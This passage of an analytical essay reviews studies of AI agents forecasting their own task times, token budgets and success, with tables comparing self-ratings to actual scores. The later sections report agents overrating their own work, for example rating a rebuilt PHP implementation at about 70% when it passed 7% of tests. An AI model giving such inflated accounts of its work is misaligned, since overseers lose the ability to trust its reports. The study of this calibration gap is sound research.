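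On long tasks, the agents expected to be about ten times as fast as a person, and sometimes far faster, so they don't simply quote human working times. For a rewrite of LuaJIT, a program that runs Lua code, Fable estimated 480 minutes for itself and 240,000 for a human, or about two years of full-time work. On short tasks the agents expected no advantage, and on OSWorld's computer-use tasks they expected people to be faster.

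The agents' error may come from underestimating how much faster than people they are. If Fable's estimates for people are right, and it takes a third of the time it expects, it is about 12 times as fast as a person, not four times as its estimates imply. The same calculation for Sol gives about 21 times instead of three. These figures are rough because the averages hide large differences between tasks.

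There is some evidence that models can estimate how long tasks take people. METR (2026) had a model estimate how long a person would need for work done by coding agents. On 34 samples, its estimates were on average within a factor of two to three of people's own estimates. But these were estimates rather than measured times, and people tend to underestimate how long their tasks will take.

### No clock, and different software

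*Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) offers a related explanation. Models are trained on a lot of text about how long tasks take people, but their prompts contain no information about how fast the models run. Generating the same 200 tokens of code might take 4 seconds on a data-centre chip and 20 seconds on a home computer.

Garikaparthi tested four models on 68 short tasks, such as writing a function or summarizing a text. The median forecast was 6.1 times the actual time for GPT-5 and 3.6 times for GPT-4o. On six longer tasks with tools, estimates were off by a factor of 5 to 10. These results agree with the August post, but two small open models underestimated their time. OLMo3-7B's median forecast was 0.55 times the actual time, and Qwen3-8B's was 0.78 times.

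The small models were presumably also trained on text about human work, so human timescales can't be the whole explanation. A model's speed may matter more. When Garikaparthi asked models after each task how long it had taken, GPT-4o's typical estimate was 42 seconds for tasks that took about 8, GPT-5's was 32 seconds for tasks that took about 19, and OLMo3-7B's was 30 seconds for tasks that took about 27. Here too, the models gave similar estimates, and the slowest one looked the most accurate.

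Garikaparthi also asked which of two tasks would take longer. On 11 pairs in which the harder task was quicker, GPT-5 chose correctly only twice. This shows that it relies on difficulty, which is reasonable because harder tasks usually take longer. Garikaparthi chose these pairs because they were exceptions.

Lacking a clock explains why agents' estimates are inaccurate, but not why they are usually too high. An agent that knew nothing about its speed could just as easily guess too low. Agents may guess too high because they base their estimates on human timescales, and they may not correct the error because they have no clock.

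Agents use signs of elapsed time when they have them. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents how long 23 finished tasks had taken. Given the full record of its work, including file dates and the running times of tests, Sol was typically off by only 7%. When the researchers removed those clues, it was off by a factor of 5.4, and Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra were off by a factor of about 2.6. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) reports that models can also use the amount of text to estimate roughly how much time has passed. Agents have neither kind of information before a task begins.

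The harness also makes forecasting harder because it changes how long the work takes. In the August experiments, GPT models took about 2.5 times as many turns in Claude Code as in Codex, but switching harnesses barely changed their forecasts, so the same forecast could be about right in one product and far too high in the other. Giving agents more information about the task didn't help either. When they could read the documentation and try out the program first, Sol's forecasts, which were already too long, got longer.

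### Forecasts of tokens are too low

Two studies found the opposite error, but they mostly had models estimate tokens instead of minutes. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested five models on box-pushing puzzles, web research, software repairs and managing a simulated warehouse. They recorded complete runs, then showed the model each stage and asked how much more it would need to finish. The model could give a range or declare the task impossible. In all 20 combinations of model and task type, ranges that were too low outnumbered ranges that were too high. The warehouse budgets covered money, simulated weeks and storage space, so no part of the test measured how long the agents themselves took in real time.

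*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that eight models underestimated how many tokens they would use on 500 software repairs. The correlation between forecast and actual use was 0.39 at best. The error was largest for the tokens an agent reads, which can run into the millions because the agent rereads its growing record at every step. Much of this rereading takes little computation because the provider can reuse earlier work, so it probably adds little to the working time.

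An agent can underestimate its tokens and overestimate its time if it thinks it writes too slowly:

working time ≈ tokens written / tokens per second

An agent that writes 80 tokens per second, about Fable 5.1's speed, finishes a 60,000-token task in 12.5 minutes. If it expects to need only 30,000 tokens but assumes a speed of 10 per second, it will forecast 50 minutes. That is four times the actual time, even though the agent expected to use half as many tokens as it did.

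This would reconcile the studies, though none of them asked the same agents for both figures on the same tasks. A simple test, which Ofengenden and Andriushchenko leave for future work, would be to tell an agent its speed before asking it how long a task will take. If its estimates became accurate, the main problem would be that the agent hadn't known its speed, which a developer could include in the system prompt.

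### Agents' ratings of their own work

Most models expect their work to be good. If old text had given them a generally low opinion of AI, they should expect it to be poor as well as slow. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 difficult software repairs, then showed each finished repair to another copy of the same model and asked for the probability that it was correct.

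| Model | Average probability of success | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

First asking the models to look for bugs lowered their overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points but didn't remove it. Before starting work, Gemini 3 Pro estimated its chance of success at 99% on average.

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) found that every model they tested overestimated how many short programming tasks it could solve. The models stayed overconfident even in a test that showed them their own failures on earlier tasks. Among the Claude models, the more capable ones were less overconfident, but the GPT and Llama models showed no such trend.

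In the August post, agents also rated their ProgramBench results from 0 to 100 so that researchers could compare the ratings with the share of hidden tests the agents' programs passed. The table's last column is the actual score plus the average error.

| Model | Actual score | Average error of the rating | Implied rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 61% | about +20 points | about 81 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65% | about +20 points | about 85 |
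| GPT-5.6 Sol | 82% | +7 points | about 89 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | −11 to −15 points | 82 to 86 |

Only Opus 5 underrated its work, but all four models' implied ratings were similar, between 80 and 90, while their actual scores ranged from 61% to 97%. Opus 5 may seem to underrate itself mainly because it scored so well, much as Opus 4.8 seemed good at forecasting time because it worked for about an hour and a half. Opus 5's average score of 97% also left it almost no room to overrate itself.

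The comparison isn't exact, because the researchers asked the two older models to judge by their "own sense of effort" but asked the newer ones only how well they had done. But Opus 5 overrated its worst work. When it and Sol tried to rebuild PHP, a widely used programming language, both rated their results at around 70%, though one had passed 7% of the tests and the other 14.5%.
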